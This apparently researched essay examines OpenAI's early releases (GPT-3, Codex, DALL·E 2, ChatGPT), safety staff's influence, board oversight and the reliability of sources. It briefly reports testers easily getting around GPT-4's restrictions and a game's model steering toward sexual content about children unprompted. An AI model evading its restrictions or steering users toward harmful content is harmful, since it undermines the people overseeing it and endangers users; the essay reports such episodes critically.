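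Altman addressed that need in an email to Microsoft in February 2021, two months after Amodei's departure became public. During negotiations over a further investment, he wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can." This is much stronger than the slight incentive Cameron described. Altman was courting an investor and had reason to exaggerate, but deciding how hard OpenAI should push its products was his job, not Cameron's.

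### The people who objected had built the model

Members of the safety group led three lines of research that made OpenAI's language products possible, though Hao's story can make the group look like bystanders to a business decision. Some critics inside the AI safety movement say the group created the product it then objected to selling.

The first was GPT-3. Amodei directed the project, which cost tens of millions of dollars, and Tom Brown, another future founder of Anthropic, was the paper's lead author. The second was scaling laws, which let a company estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it. Jared Kaplan, a close friend of Amodei's who worked part time at OpenAI, published a paper on them in January 2020 with Amodei, Brown and others. The third was RLHF. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had presented the method in 2017 with Amodei, Brown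 and Leike. They trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots using human feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. Needing so little feedback made the method practical.

Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that RLHF does not make a model smarter but "bridges the gap between the human and the model." People will pay for a model that understands what they want, so research meant to make models follow human wishes was bound to make them easier to sell.

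The group does not deny that it pursued scale. In a 2022 interview that Matuschak quotes, Amodei described its work at OpenAI as a focused bet on "scaling plus safety." The dispute is about whether its reasons for scaling were good.

#### Somebody else would have done it

Amodei's group expected that another company would soon build such models if OpenAI did not. The critics respond with Hao's evidence that other companies moved slowly. She reports that Google's leaders turned down Jeff Dean's plan for a single giant model, and that Facebook's leaders showed no interest when their researchers saw GPT-3 and asked for computing power. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu began work on large models but treated them as one project among many. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in his country could have raised $1 billion without explaining exactly what the technology would look like and what it would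 be good for.

Connor Leahy, the student who had reproduced GPT-2 and was by then studying such models full time, made a similar point to Shevlane. Before GPT-3, he said, most researchers thought scaling was silly and not something serious people did. Leahy considered this prejudice useful because it slowed progress toward dangerous systems, and he said OpenAI "just torched all of that." He called it potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. Leahy had nearly published a copy of GPT-2 the year before, so he had presumably changed his mind about what was dangerous, or thought GPT-3 was a much larger step.

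But somebody would very probably have trained a giant language model eventually, because so many people were spending more each year. Shevlane cites an estimate that the computation behind leading AI systems had grown about ten billion times since 2010. In a June 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's Kevin Scott said he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far Google was ahead of Microsoft in training models. In March of that year, Rich Sutton, a respected AI researcher, had argued in a widely read essay that simple methods using more computation beat clever ones in the long run.

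But "eventually" could have meant several years later, and the group's critics care about those years. Amodei's own recollections support them. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the early scaling experiments were so simple that anyone could have done them if told that they mattered, and that a "single digit number of people" had driven the whole field forward by realizing this. If so few people realized it, their decisions to go ahead and to publish must have affected the timing. The critics seem to be right about this, although nobody can say how many years OpenAI saved its competitors.

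#### A lead would buy time for safety

Amodei wanted OpenAI to get far ahead, keep the model private for a while, and use the time to make it safe. This could work only if the lead stayed secret and the company was willing to wait, and the critics say neither was true.

They point out that the group gave away much of its knowledge. Its scaling-laws paper came out in the same month that, by Cameron's account, OpenAI started its internal API. Every well-funded laboratory could learn from the paper that more computing power would reliably produce a better model. OpenAI was then delaying the GPT-3 paper to avoid speeding up its rivals, but a competitor with enough money could already guess from the earlier paper what to try.

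They also point out that Amodei controlled the training of GPT-3 but not its release. His plan was risky because its second half depended on other people's restraint, especially since he had distrusted those people since 2018. Finally, they doubt that the group gained much safety in return. They regard the use of RLHF on commercial models as superficial, and they think customers and regulators would have forced any company selling a chatbot to use something similar.

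The best reply is that OpenAI did get a lead. Shevlane found that by February 2022, around two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published a comparable model that people could freely download. Others had caught up with GPT-2 in four to seven months. GPT-3 had taken more than 100 times as much computation to train, and few groups had enough chips or the engineers to run so many together. This made it much harder to copy for the amateurs and students who had undermined the plan for GPT-2. Wealthy companies faced less of an obstacle, and DeepMind had described its own giant language model, Gopher, by the end of 2021.

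So one part of Amodei's reasoning was sound. For a time, OpenAI could have kept GPT-3 from the public without somebody else releasing a free equivalent. It used much of that time to build a business. The group may have been wrong to assume that a company with an expensive lead would choose to wait.

#### Unused chips could cause a sudden jump

The third reason is the risk of a "hardware overhang." If chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful while developers train only small models, AI could improve enormously in a short time once somebody uses all the available chips, and society would have no chance to adjust. Developers who scale up early use the chips as they arrive, so progress comes in smaller steps. The company held this view as well as the safety group, and *Gods and Demons* notes that the term appeared in OpenAI's research road map for 2021. Altman later wrote that the safest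 path was to start early and then progress slowly, partly because this would leave fewer unused chips.

The critics reply that buying chips leads manufacturers to make more of them. Microsoft built new data centers for OpenAI's work, and Nvidia increased production when chips ran short, so early scaling may have increased the chip supply it was supposed to use up. They add that a reckless company could use the same argument to justify moving at any speed. Altman later asked investors in the United Arab Emirates to pay for a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, which is hard to reconcile with worrying about too many chips.

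Christiano has given the most careful defense. He wrote that in hindsight the overhang seemed to have been real, and he estimated that reducing it did more good than all the extra safety research the field would have done if progress had been slower. He defends the RLHF work similarly, arguing that without it people would have underestimated language models for longer and the change would have been more abrupt when they discovered their mistake. Christiano invented the method, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But his argument does not depend on trusting OpenAI's leaders, and in that respect it is stronger than the argument about using a lead.

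He has also said that a lasting global pause in advanced AI development would reduce risk further if it covered hardware. This need not be the reversal some critics see, since a pause that included chips would prevent an overhang from building up. He defended scaling in a world where chip production continued regardless, and OpenAI, a small customer in 2020, could not have stopped that production. GPT-3's cost also supports his argument, because Google or Microsoft could easily have paid tens of millions of dollars for such a model years before anyone did. The objection that demand creates supply is much stronger for the years after ChatGPT, when AI companies became some of the chipmakers' largest customers.

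#### The option of refusing

The critics think Amodei's group should have refused to build larger models. They contrast it with Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, who asked in a paper whether language models could be too big. According to SuperSummary, she was concerned that GPT-3 entrenched stereotypes about gender, race and religion. Google told her to withdraw the paper, and she lost her job in the dispute that followed. Gebru objected to building ever larger models, whereas Amodei's group objected mainly to what OpenAI did with them.

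Her case shows that a researcher could take the stricter position, but that doing so could end her influence inside the company. Defenders of the safety group argue from such cases that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on the strongest models, the people who remain will worry less, and that this could do more harm than a slightly faster schedule. Whether this argument holds for GPT-3 depends on what the worried people changed while they were there.

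### Stopping, delaying and shaping the API

Nobody stopped the API, and none of the accounts describes a formal attempt to stop it. The group's best chance to do so came earlier, when Amodei was deciding how large to make GPT-3. He had more than half of the company's computing power for it, and colleagues who preferred to increase model size gradually would have supported a smaller model, but he used his authority to make it as large as possible. By the time others wanted to sell GPT-3, his control over training, which was his main source of power, no longer mattered to the decision.

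According to Cameron, staff delayed the paper, but there is no sign that they delayed the product. The timing suggests that delaying only the paper could achieve little. It kept a technical document from researchers for a few months, and then the API showed customers far more vividly what GPT-3 could do.

Safety staff's main influence was on the terms of access. Robin, another of Shevlane's interviewees, saw the API as a way to prevent misuse, but Shevlane does not claim that the company's leaders chose it for this reason. They may have mainly wanted a business, with protection against misuse as a bonus, because charging for a model also requires control over who can use it.

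The rules that cost OpenAI money are therefore the best evidence of safety staff's influence. Keeping the model on its own servers protected the company's technology without reducing sales, but reviewing every application before launch slowed customers down, and restricting open-ended uses turned some of them away. A company interested only in revenue would have had less reason to review applications or restrict uses. Even according to SuperSummary's summary of Hao's much bleaker account, the company "largely" overruled requests for tighter controls, which implies that it accepted some of them.

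OpenAI imposed those reviews on outside developers who asked for access. Microsoft had its own license and could put GPT-3 into its own products. The rights GeekWire found in the court documents concern cloud computing, money and control over the company's structure, and none is a safety condition on how Microsoft could use a model.

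## What safety staff could change from 2021 to the launch of ChatGPT

The safety staff at OpenAI in 2021 were less senior than Dario Amodei had been, and none of them ran the company's main research. They influenced releases by reviewing what customers wanted to build, writing the usage rules and testing new models. There was also a joint committee with Microsoft for the strongest models.

### Customer review

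A developer could experiment with GPT-3 but needed OpenAI's approval before offering an application to the public. OpenAI listed several other checks in its March 2022 post. Staff set token quotas, which capped how much text a customer could process, and rate limits, which capped how fast. They tried unfamiliar uses with a few customers first and reviewed safety incidents and major launches afterward. Approval was the strongest check, because a reviewer could keep a product off the market.

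*I Led Product Safety at OpenAI* (2025), a New York Times essay by Steven Adler, describes how his team found in the spring of 2021 that players of a text adventure game built on OpenAI's models were using it for sexual fantasies, some of them about children or violent abductions. Players usually started these stories, but the model sometimes steered toward them on its own. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. After months of argument over what to allow, OpenAI banned all erotic uses of its models.

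Adler wrote to criticize OpenAI's plan to allow erotica again, so he had a reason to stress how bad things had been, but reporting from the time supports him. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) identified the game as AI Dungeon, made by the startup Latitude. OpenAI's monitoring had found the stories about children, and the company told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude added a filter that also caught harmless phrases, such as a reference to an 8-year-old laptop, and players protested that employees could now read their private stories. OpenAI enforced the rule even though AI Dungeon was one of the API's best-known early customers and had helped to advertise GPT-3.

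The same year, OpenAI cut off access to GPT-3 for Jason Rohrer, a game designer whose Project December let people talk to chatbots with personalities they had written themselves. One user had made a chatbot modeled on his dead fiancée. According to The Register (Quach, 2021), OpenAI wanted Rohrer to add a content filter and a tool for monitoring conversations, and he refused. OpenAI was therefore treating an open-ended chatbot as a risky product about a year before it released one.

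These cases show that safety staff could impose costs on customers, at least on small ones. But OpenAI loosened its control over customers step by step, as the change log of its usage policies records:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | OpenAI clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts |
| November 2021 | It opened the API without a waiting list and added rules about content |
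| October 25, 2022 | Developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application |
| November 9, 2022 | Developers no longer had to register applications, and OpenAI would look for violations by automated and manual monitoring |

The last change came three weeks before ChatGPT launched, when safety staff gave up the chance to reject a developer's application before release but kept the power to intervene afterward. It is not clear who pushed for this. The commercial advantage is obvious, and OpenAI had already said in its March post that its safety requirements should avoid "excessive friction" for developers. But a product safety team could also have preferred monitoring, because it shows what users actually do, not just what a developer plans. AI Dungeon had shown how far the two could differ.

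### Codex and GitHub Copilot

Codex was a product built on the coding ability that, according to Hao, had alarmed Amodei's group. There is no well-documented attempt inside OpenAI to stop it. Amodei's group had left by then, and the remaining policy researchers concentrated on more immediate dangers.

Their analysis takes up a good part of the Codex paper. Chen and colleagues reported that Codex solved 28.8% of a new set of programming problems, while GPT-3 solved none. They warned that users might trust code that only looked right, and that the model could suggest insecure code. They also concluded that Codex did not yet make malware much easier to write. For the near term, they recommended limiting how often people could use the model and watching for abuse.

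OpenAI largely did what its researchers recommended. It offered Codex through a private beta, free at first, and set up its detection tools to look for malware. In March 2022 it published a research agenda on how code-writing models might affect jobs, and invited outside economists and other researchers to work on it. OpenAI admitted then that it did not understand its models' net effect on the labor market, and it kept offering them while it studied the question.

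Copilot reached the public through GitHub, which Microsoft owns and which opened a preview on June 29, 2021, about a week before the Codex paper came out. Copilot ran on what the paper calls a distinct production version of Codex, so the published analysis did not describe exactly the model programmers were using. That August, researchers at New York University published *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce and colleagues, 2021), for which they had Copilot write 1,689 programs in situations where security mistakes are common. About 40% of the programs had a weakness an attacker might exploit.

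OpenAI's researchers had foreseen the problem of insecure code, and Copilot launched with it anyway. But insecure code is a familiar fault in human programmers' work too, and nothing suggests that safety staff thought it justified a delay. Copilot is better evidence of who controlled the release. GitHub chose when to launch and what to tell its users, and OpenAI's customer reviewers had no obvious power over a partner that already held a license.

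### DALL·E 2

OpenAI took precautions with DALL·E 2, its image generator, that it had not taken with Codex. It released the system through its own website, so it controlled every user's access directly. *DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations* (2022), which policy staff wrote, describes a first stage in which up to 400 people would get access. Of these, 200 were OpenAI employees and 165 were "company friends," including directors, a few Microsoft employees, and friends and relatives of staff. Only 25 were researchers studying the system's risks, and 10 were artists.

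Staff also removed many sexual and violent pictures from DALL·E 2's training data, blocked certain requests, and refused uploaded photographs that showed realistic faces. Filtering out sexual images removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, because so many of the sexual images showed women. OpenAI had warned in a footnote to its March 2022 post that filtering training data "can introduce harmful biases," so staff knew about this kind of problem a month before DALL·E 2 appeared.

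DALL·E 2 is also the best-documented case of people asking for more safeguards than OpenAI adopted. OpenAI had recruited 23 outside experts to look for harmful uses. Khari Johnson of Wired spoke to about half of them for *DALL-E 2 Creates Incredible Images—and Biased Ones You Don't See* (2022), and several said they had recommended releasing the system without the ability to generate faces. One had asked the system eight times for pictures such as an angry man or a man in a prison cell, and every result showed a man of color.

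OpenAI let the model keep generating faces but asked early users not to share realistic ones. This request addressed the danger of fake photographs but did little about stereotypes, which the model still produced. The outside testers had therefore changed the terms of the release but not the product. They had no vote, so OpenAI could reject their advice, and a tester who disagreed could only speak to a reporter.

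OpenAI paired these limits with the label "research preview", which showed users that the terms were provisional and let the company tighten or relax them as it learned. By May, users had made more than three million images. Jang reported that the company's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared. Human reviewers confirmed a violation in about 30% of the flagged cases. OpenAI used these figures to justify letting in more people. Kahn's later portrait of a company in a hurry hardly fits OpenAI at this point.

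The figures give the decision only limited support, because they count only the rule-breaking images that OpenAI's systems caught, and an image that reinforced a stereotype broke no rule. In July OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waiting list and selling extra images. In September it let users upload and edit photographs of real faces, and then it dropped the waiting list. The early limits had lasted less than six months. Safety staff could fairly say they had used the time to build better filters, even if competition also hurried the company, as one former employee told Kahn.

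### The Deployment Safety Board

Customer review did not cover Microsoft, and the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to fill part of that gap. Microsoft (2023) wrote in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021. They had agreed that models above certain capability levels needed a joint review before their first release, or before either company put them into a new product. This gave safety concerns a formal place in the partnership, which the 2019 investment agreement apparently had not done.

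Two episodes from late 2022, when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, show how the procedure worked. Both come from Hagey's reporting on why the directors later dismissed Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from her book, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

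The committee evidently examined individual features and did not simply approve whatever came to it, or Toner would have had nothing to discover. But the directors relied on Altman to tell them what it had decided. If he misreported its decisions, by mistake or on purpose, the directors could believe that a check had taken place when it had not. Hagey's finding does not show that OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval.

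The second episode is a clearer failure. Hagey found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman had not told the directors. Fortune had already reported in 2023 that users in India seemed to have encountered Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot months before it alarmed American journalists that February. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models." That statement was compatible with a later test of GPT-4 but gave readers no reason to suspect one.

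Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, revealed the test in June 2024 in Kevin Roose's article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. Microsoft first denied it, then told the New York Times that Bing had run small tests using an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the joint committee had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft had no reason to invent this, so the basic account is fairly reliable. It is much less clear how many people took part and what harm they might have faced.

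The test shows that the committee depended on both companies bringing it their plans. A partner that had the model on its own computers could start a trial without asking, much as Amodei's group had feared in 2019. OpenAI staff also had limited means of finding out, because the users were Microsoft's. In a deposition that lawyers played in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner also compared building AI models to alchemy, because nobody had a settled way to test whether they were safe.

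Nathan Labenz, a technology entrepreneur and outside tester who spent part of the autumn of 2022 trying to make an early GPT-4 misbehave, thought the directors knew too little to supervise any of this. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recounts approaching a director and finding that the board had not tried GPT-4 and did not know how easily testers could get around its restrictions. His account relies on his own memory, and he published it just after Altman's dismissal, when it had become newsworthy. It agrees, however, with what the directors have said about how little information reached them.

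### The decision to launch ChatGPT

While a few people tested GPT-4, another team had a chatbot that OpenAI was unsure how to use. Kahn reported that the team had begun building it in early 2022 because conversation seemed a good way to collect the human feedback that RLHF needs. Testers were lukewarm, and Greg Brockman told Kahn that people did not know what to talk to it about. The company switched to building expert chatbots for particular professions, found that it lacked the right training data, and returned to the general one. Brockman described releasing it as something like a Hail Mary, a desperate last attempt, and said he had doubted that it would work.

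Hao explains the timing differently. In her account, OpenAI's leaders heard in November 2022 that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot, decided to release one first, and gave their staff two weeks. The rumor was false. Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, but was holding it back. OpenAI's engineers prepared enough computing capacity for 100,000 users, which suggests that they expected a modest launch. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 family, was already on sale to developers through the API, and the team mainly added training for conversation and a simple web page.

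People who built ChatGPT have given a calmer version on the record. According to The Verge (2024), the group of early testers was small enough that Nick Turley, who ran the product, emailed each of them every day. About 10% of them used the chatbot daily, and two startup founders kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day, which the team later saw as an early sign that it would last. In mid-November, John Schulman, a co-founder who led the work on reinforcement learning, made the final decision to launch on November 30. The team canceled its Thanksgiving plans. One member recalled that much of the system was already built.

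The accounts agree on the two weeks and the hurry, and those points are well established because one account comes from Hao's sources and the other from named builders. They disagree about who decided and why. Both could be right about different steps if Schulman judged the chatbot ready after the executives had told the team to move. Nobody in The Verge's version mentions Anthropic, but people who built a famous product have little reason to say they rushed it out because of a mistaken rumor.

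An email from October 1, 2022 makes Hao's explanation more likely. In it, Altman wrote to the directors about releasing a language model with roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it "before Stability or someone else does," and thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new companies to raise money. Willison published the passage after the email became an exhibit in the Musk trial. Altman was writing about a different project, which OpenAI did not carry out at the time, but the email shows that eight weeks before ChatGPT he saw getting ahead of rivals as a good reason to release a model, and told the directors so.

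OpenAI also needed money. Kahn saw documents that projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million, excluding employees' stock options. The company was raising a large investment when it launched ChatGPT. It told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence, and the executives' surprise at the chatbot's popularity supports this. Altman said he had expected about a tenth of the attention. OpenAI had bought enough capacity for 100,000 users, and it would probably have bought more if it had launched ChatGPT to impress investors.

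#### Objections before the launch

There is little sign that safety staff opposed releasing ChatGPT. The closest evidence is in a 2023 Atlantic article by Hao and Warzel, who report that a few employees were uncomfortable with rushing out a conversational model. OpenAI was already stretched by its preparations for GPT-4, and its new tool for monitoring how people used its products was unfinished. Other employees expected few problems because the company had already tested and improved GPT-3.5. A summary of a later Atlantic article, *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, also mentions internal concerns about readiness but doesn't identify who raised them.

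None of these reports names an objector or quotes a document, and none describes a request to postpone the launch or a condition that safety staff wanted and the leaders refused. Hao and Warzel describe concerns about whether the company could cope, but do not say that anyone predicted a particular harm. The concerns proved sound after the launch, when, they report, OpenAI had to move members of an already small trust and safety staff from work on other kinds of abuse to deal with the surge, and some employees struggled with their mental health.

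Safety staff may have been quiet partly because OpenAI had not asked for their views. According to Hao and Warzel, the launch was so low-key that many employees outside the project, including some in safety jobs, did not notice it. The two-week schedule left little time for objections, and calling the chatbot a "research preview" made them seem less necessary. OpenAI had used the same label for DALL·E 2, but it limited that release to 400 selected users at first and set no such limit on ChatGPT.

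Safety staff may also have thought the risk was small. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 for months, and a malicious user gained little from a friendlier version. This was the strongest argument for releasing ChatGPT quickly, and it was reasonable in November 2022. Its weakness was that the earlier safeguards assumed users were developers, who had to pay, write software and, until that autumn, submit an application to OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the March post that it had drawn its lessons from such customers, though it expected some of those lessons to apply to companies' own consumer products too.

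Safety work still shaped what the public got. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF to decline some harmful requests, and it used a separate classifier to warn about or block some content. Project December had lost its access to GPT-3 because it lacked a filter and monitoring, and ChatGPT had versions of both. Rules that OpenAI had spent years setting for customers had become features of its own product, even if the people who wrote them had no part in deciding when to launch it.

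### What the directors knew

The nonprofit's board had the authority to ask about all of this, but most of its members did not know that the launch was coming. Toner complained publicly about this in a May 2024 podcast, eighteen months after the launch. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying, "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." In a longer extract in Marcus's *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, she adds that Altman several times gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well the processes worked or what to change.

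She repeated the story under oath for the Musk trial. Lopatto reported that she had seen screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things." The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that Musk's side used her testimony to support its claim that OpenAI hid important decisions from its board.

Two other former directors supported her at the trial. Tasha McCauley testified that the directors could not be confident that the information they received let them make "decisions in an informed way." *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch report, lists the launch of ChatGPT among the things Altman had not told them about. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication," according to The Standard's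 *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

All three had a side in the dispute. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, while Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Toner remembers being unsurprised and Zilis remembers alarm, but they agree on the fact, which a single email announcing the launch could easily have disproved. "The board" is also a loose term here, because Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were directors themselves. The people left out were the outside directors, whose job was to watch the other three.

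Altman disputed Toner's recollection in 2024, saying that OpenAI had talked with its board about its plans for releasing models and that GPT-3.5 had been available for about eight months when ChatGPT launched. Both statements are compatible with her account. The October email shows that he discussed release strategy with the directors, but a director could know the general plan and still learn from Twitter that OpenAI had opened a chatbot to the public.

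The directors also had some contact with safety staff. In the March 2022 post, which Adler, Miles Brundage and Jan Leike helped to write, OpenAI thanked Toner for her comments. She could have heard about customer rules and misuse from the people who handled them. But she lacked notice of a specific decision in time to ask about it, and the safety staff who might have told her may not have known either.

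It is hard to know what the outside directors would have done if they had been warned about ChatGPT. They have complained about being kept uninformed, but none of them has said that she would have tried to stop the launch. Toner's later writing hints at her view. In a 2023 paper, she and her co-authors contrasted the launch with Anthropic's choice to hold Claude back, and wrote that ChatGPT had appeared to set off "frantic corner-cutting" at other companies. But they wrote this after seeing what followed the launch. In November 2022, a director told about a free test version of a model already on sale might well have raised no objection.

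## How reliable the accounts are

The three former directors who testified about ChatGPT's launch each had a side in the dispute, as does almost everyone who has described OpenAI's early releases. Altman runs the company, Amodei runs a competitor, and most of the court evidence exists because Musk, another competitor, sued. Since excluding interested witnesses would leave almost nobody, it is more useful to check whether someone wrote a claim down at the time, whether the speaker saw the event, whether a second report comes from a different witness, and what the speaker stood to gain. The interview date also matters, because anyone who spoke after November 2023 knew how events had turned out.

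### Documents against memory

Emails can establish dates and exact wording in a way that memories cannot. Hao quotes emails only when she has a copy or they appear in lawsuits, so readers can be nearly certain that Altman called the company's groups "tribes." But an email proves only what its author chose to tell the recipient. Altman was asking Microsoft for more money in 2021 when he promised to make it a lot of money quickly, so the promise doesn't prove that he expected to do so.

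Written records can also contradict each other. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. They report that Karnofsky, while on OpenAI's board, objected to the new capped-profit structure because he thought it undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record him voting against it, but the official minutes record an abstention. OpenAI gave the reporters the minutes and said several employees remembered an abstention. According to the reporters, a lawyer for the board had warned that a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further." If so, someone had a motive to soften the minutes, and they are not clearly more reliable than the notes.

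Amodei's notes are the largest body of early evidence to come out in 2026. Tech Brew reports that they run to more than 200 pages, all from his time at OpenAI. They are more reliable than his later interviews on dates and wording, because he wrote them before he had a rival company to promote. But he was involved in the disputes he recorded and may have written the notes to support his side.

The conference-room argument of early 2020 and its subject are well established, but Altman's exact words, which make the story so damaging, are not. Hagey and Jin reported that Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. In Amodei's notes, as Farrow and Marantz describe them, Altman said he had it on "good authority" that the siblings were plotting a coup. Altman told the reporters that he had accused the siblings only of "political behavior."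 In all three versions, he accused them of disloyalty. A person briefed on the exchange said that moments after making the claim, Altman denied having made it. Altman said that was not quite how he remembered it.

Altman often answers such reports by saying he does not remember, which neither confirms nor denies them. A busy executive might honestly forget a conversation from years earlier, but his answer means that nobody has contradicted the other side's version.

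Documents can also repeat secondhand claims that nobody checked. In 2023 Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Lawyers in Musk's case questioned him about it on October 1, 2025, and a forum user later posted *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in the memo had come from Mira Murati. One section accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about the Deployment Safety Board, the joint committee with Microsoft. Sutskever had not asked Kwon. He did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He had believed Murati and had not thought to check.

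### One witness behind several reports

Hao's and Hagey's books came out on the same day and largely agree about Altman. Transformer noted that Hao corroborates, and often expands on, virtually everything in Hagey's book. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two had worked from different sources. Writers on the books cite a New York Times review by Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor, for the claim that Hao and Hagey used mostly the same sources, though some who cite him say only that the sources were similar. The second wording is safer, because many of the people spoke anonymously and outsiders cannot count the overlap.

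Even without a count, the accounts probably share many of their sources for the most important scenes. Australian Book Review reports that Hao did more than 150 interviews with over ninety current and former OpenAI employees and executives. But a quarrel among four executives has only four direct witnesses, and anyone else a reporter interviews heard about it, directly or indirectly, from them.

Two reports of the same detail are stronger evidence if they rely on different witnesses. Suppose a witness gets a given detail wrong one time in five. If two reporters rely on different witnesses who err independently, both reports will be wrong about one time in 25. If they rely on the same witness, both will be wrong one time in five, as if only one of them had written about it. The second report still makes it less likely that the first reporter misquoted or misunderstood the witness, so it is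 good evidence of what people at OpenAI were saying, but weaker evidence that they were right.

Murati is probably the clearest example of a shared source. According to Transformer, Hagey's book traces the move against Altman to Murati and Sutskever, and Sutskever's deposition shows how much of his evidence came from her. He wrote in his memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He got this from Murati, who had told him about a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. A director who heard the story from Murati and then read it in the memo might have thought that two executives had confirmed it.

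Secondhand information can still be correct. The Economist summarizes both books as saying that colleagues had doubted Altman's candor long before OpenAI, and Hagey reported that Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator, fired him. Murati also testified, according to a trial report in Khaleej Times (2026), that Altman had sown chaos and distrust among the top executives. Her sworn testimony is stronger evidence than Sutskever's memo because she was describing her own experience and opposing lawyers could question her.

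The major 2026 articles have the same weakness. Hagey and Jin published in March, Farrow and Marantz in April, and Roose in September, and all three articles cover many of the same scenes from 2017 to 2020. Confirmation from the other side is stronger evidence than another article. For instance, Hagey and Jin reported that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could remove him, and all three men then confirmed to The New Yorker that some such agreement existed. Brockman called it informal and said Altman had offered it even though Brockman and Sutskever objected. It is now well established that the arrangement existed, and the participants disagree only about what it meant.

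The three teams also reported the 2017 idea of selling AGI to governments. Jack Clark, quoted by name in The New Yorker, said Brockman aimed to set up a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every country had to pay. Brockman says he was not serious. Farrow and Marantz report that the company dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, but according to Long's summary of Roose, it lapsed because Microsoft's money made it unnecessary. Several accounts agree that the plan existed but differ on what ended it. This is common in reporting on OpenAI, and the disputed part is usually what matters most to people who want to know what safety staff achieved.

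### Access and its absence

OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao's book, while Altman took part in Hagey's. Shortly before publication, Altman posted about the coming books on social media. Hao told Big Think that he said people should read the two he had participated in, and since there were only three, he "was basically telling people not to read mine." This is her paraphrase of the post, and she had a grievance. She added that the post drew a lot of attention to her book, and that OpenAI had not responded to the book since.

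OpenAI's silence is weak evidence about whether Hao is right. A company with a good rebuttal might still say nothing after learning that criticizing a book helps sell it. OpenAI also had reasons to avoid arguing publicly about private conversations while defending a lawsuit over the same events.

Hagey's access gave her material Hao could not get, including Altman's own recollections and introductions to his family and friends. Some of it is impossible to check. Altman told her that as a child he already believed computers would someday learn to think, and a list of interests he supposedly wrote at the start of college has AI at the top. As the head of an AI company, he has an obvious interest in such memories. His help may also have affected how Hagey interprets him. The Economist thought she explained away some of his behavior as dislike of conflict and the ordinary haste of Silicon Valley.

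Transformer criticized her for letting Altman have the last word about OpenAI's exit agreements, which had barred departing employees from criticizing the company. Former employees who had signed one, and current employees who hoped to keep their jobs, had good reason to speak anonymously. Anonymity is therefore not a sign that a source is lying, though it prevents readers from judging the source's motives. Named sources are not necessarily reliable either. Amodei's on-the-record denial that his group left over commercialization, for example, protects his own company.

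Hao had the opposite problem. She told The Nerve that she had learned early in her career to work without "front-door access," and that many struggling publications depend on the scoops that companies give them. This freed her from having to please OpenAI. But people who take risks to talk to a reporter are more likely to be unhappy than those who don't, and Hao could not ask Altman for his side of a private conversation. She describes in detail how Amodei's group reacted to the Microsoft deal but writes much less about why Altman found the terms acceptable. She partly makes up for this with his internal emails, including the one in which he conceded that her 2020 profile was fair on an important point.

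### The water error

In November 2025 Hao acknowledged a serious mistake in *Empire of AI*. She had written that a data center Google proposed near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organization in Washington, caught the error, WIRED (2025) reported. Hao criticizes effective altruism in the book, but she thanked him for the correction.

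Hao (2025) explained the error on her website. She had compared the projected water use of Google's data center with a Chilean government document on residential water use in Cerrillos, a community of about 88,000 people. The document labeled its figures as liters when they were in cubic meters, so it understated residents' use by a factor of 1,000. With the correct units, residents used about 5.1 billion liters in 2019, and the data center could use about 5.3 billion a year. The corrected sentence says that the data center could use more water than the entire population, and the ratio is about 1.05.

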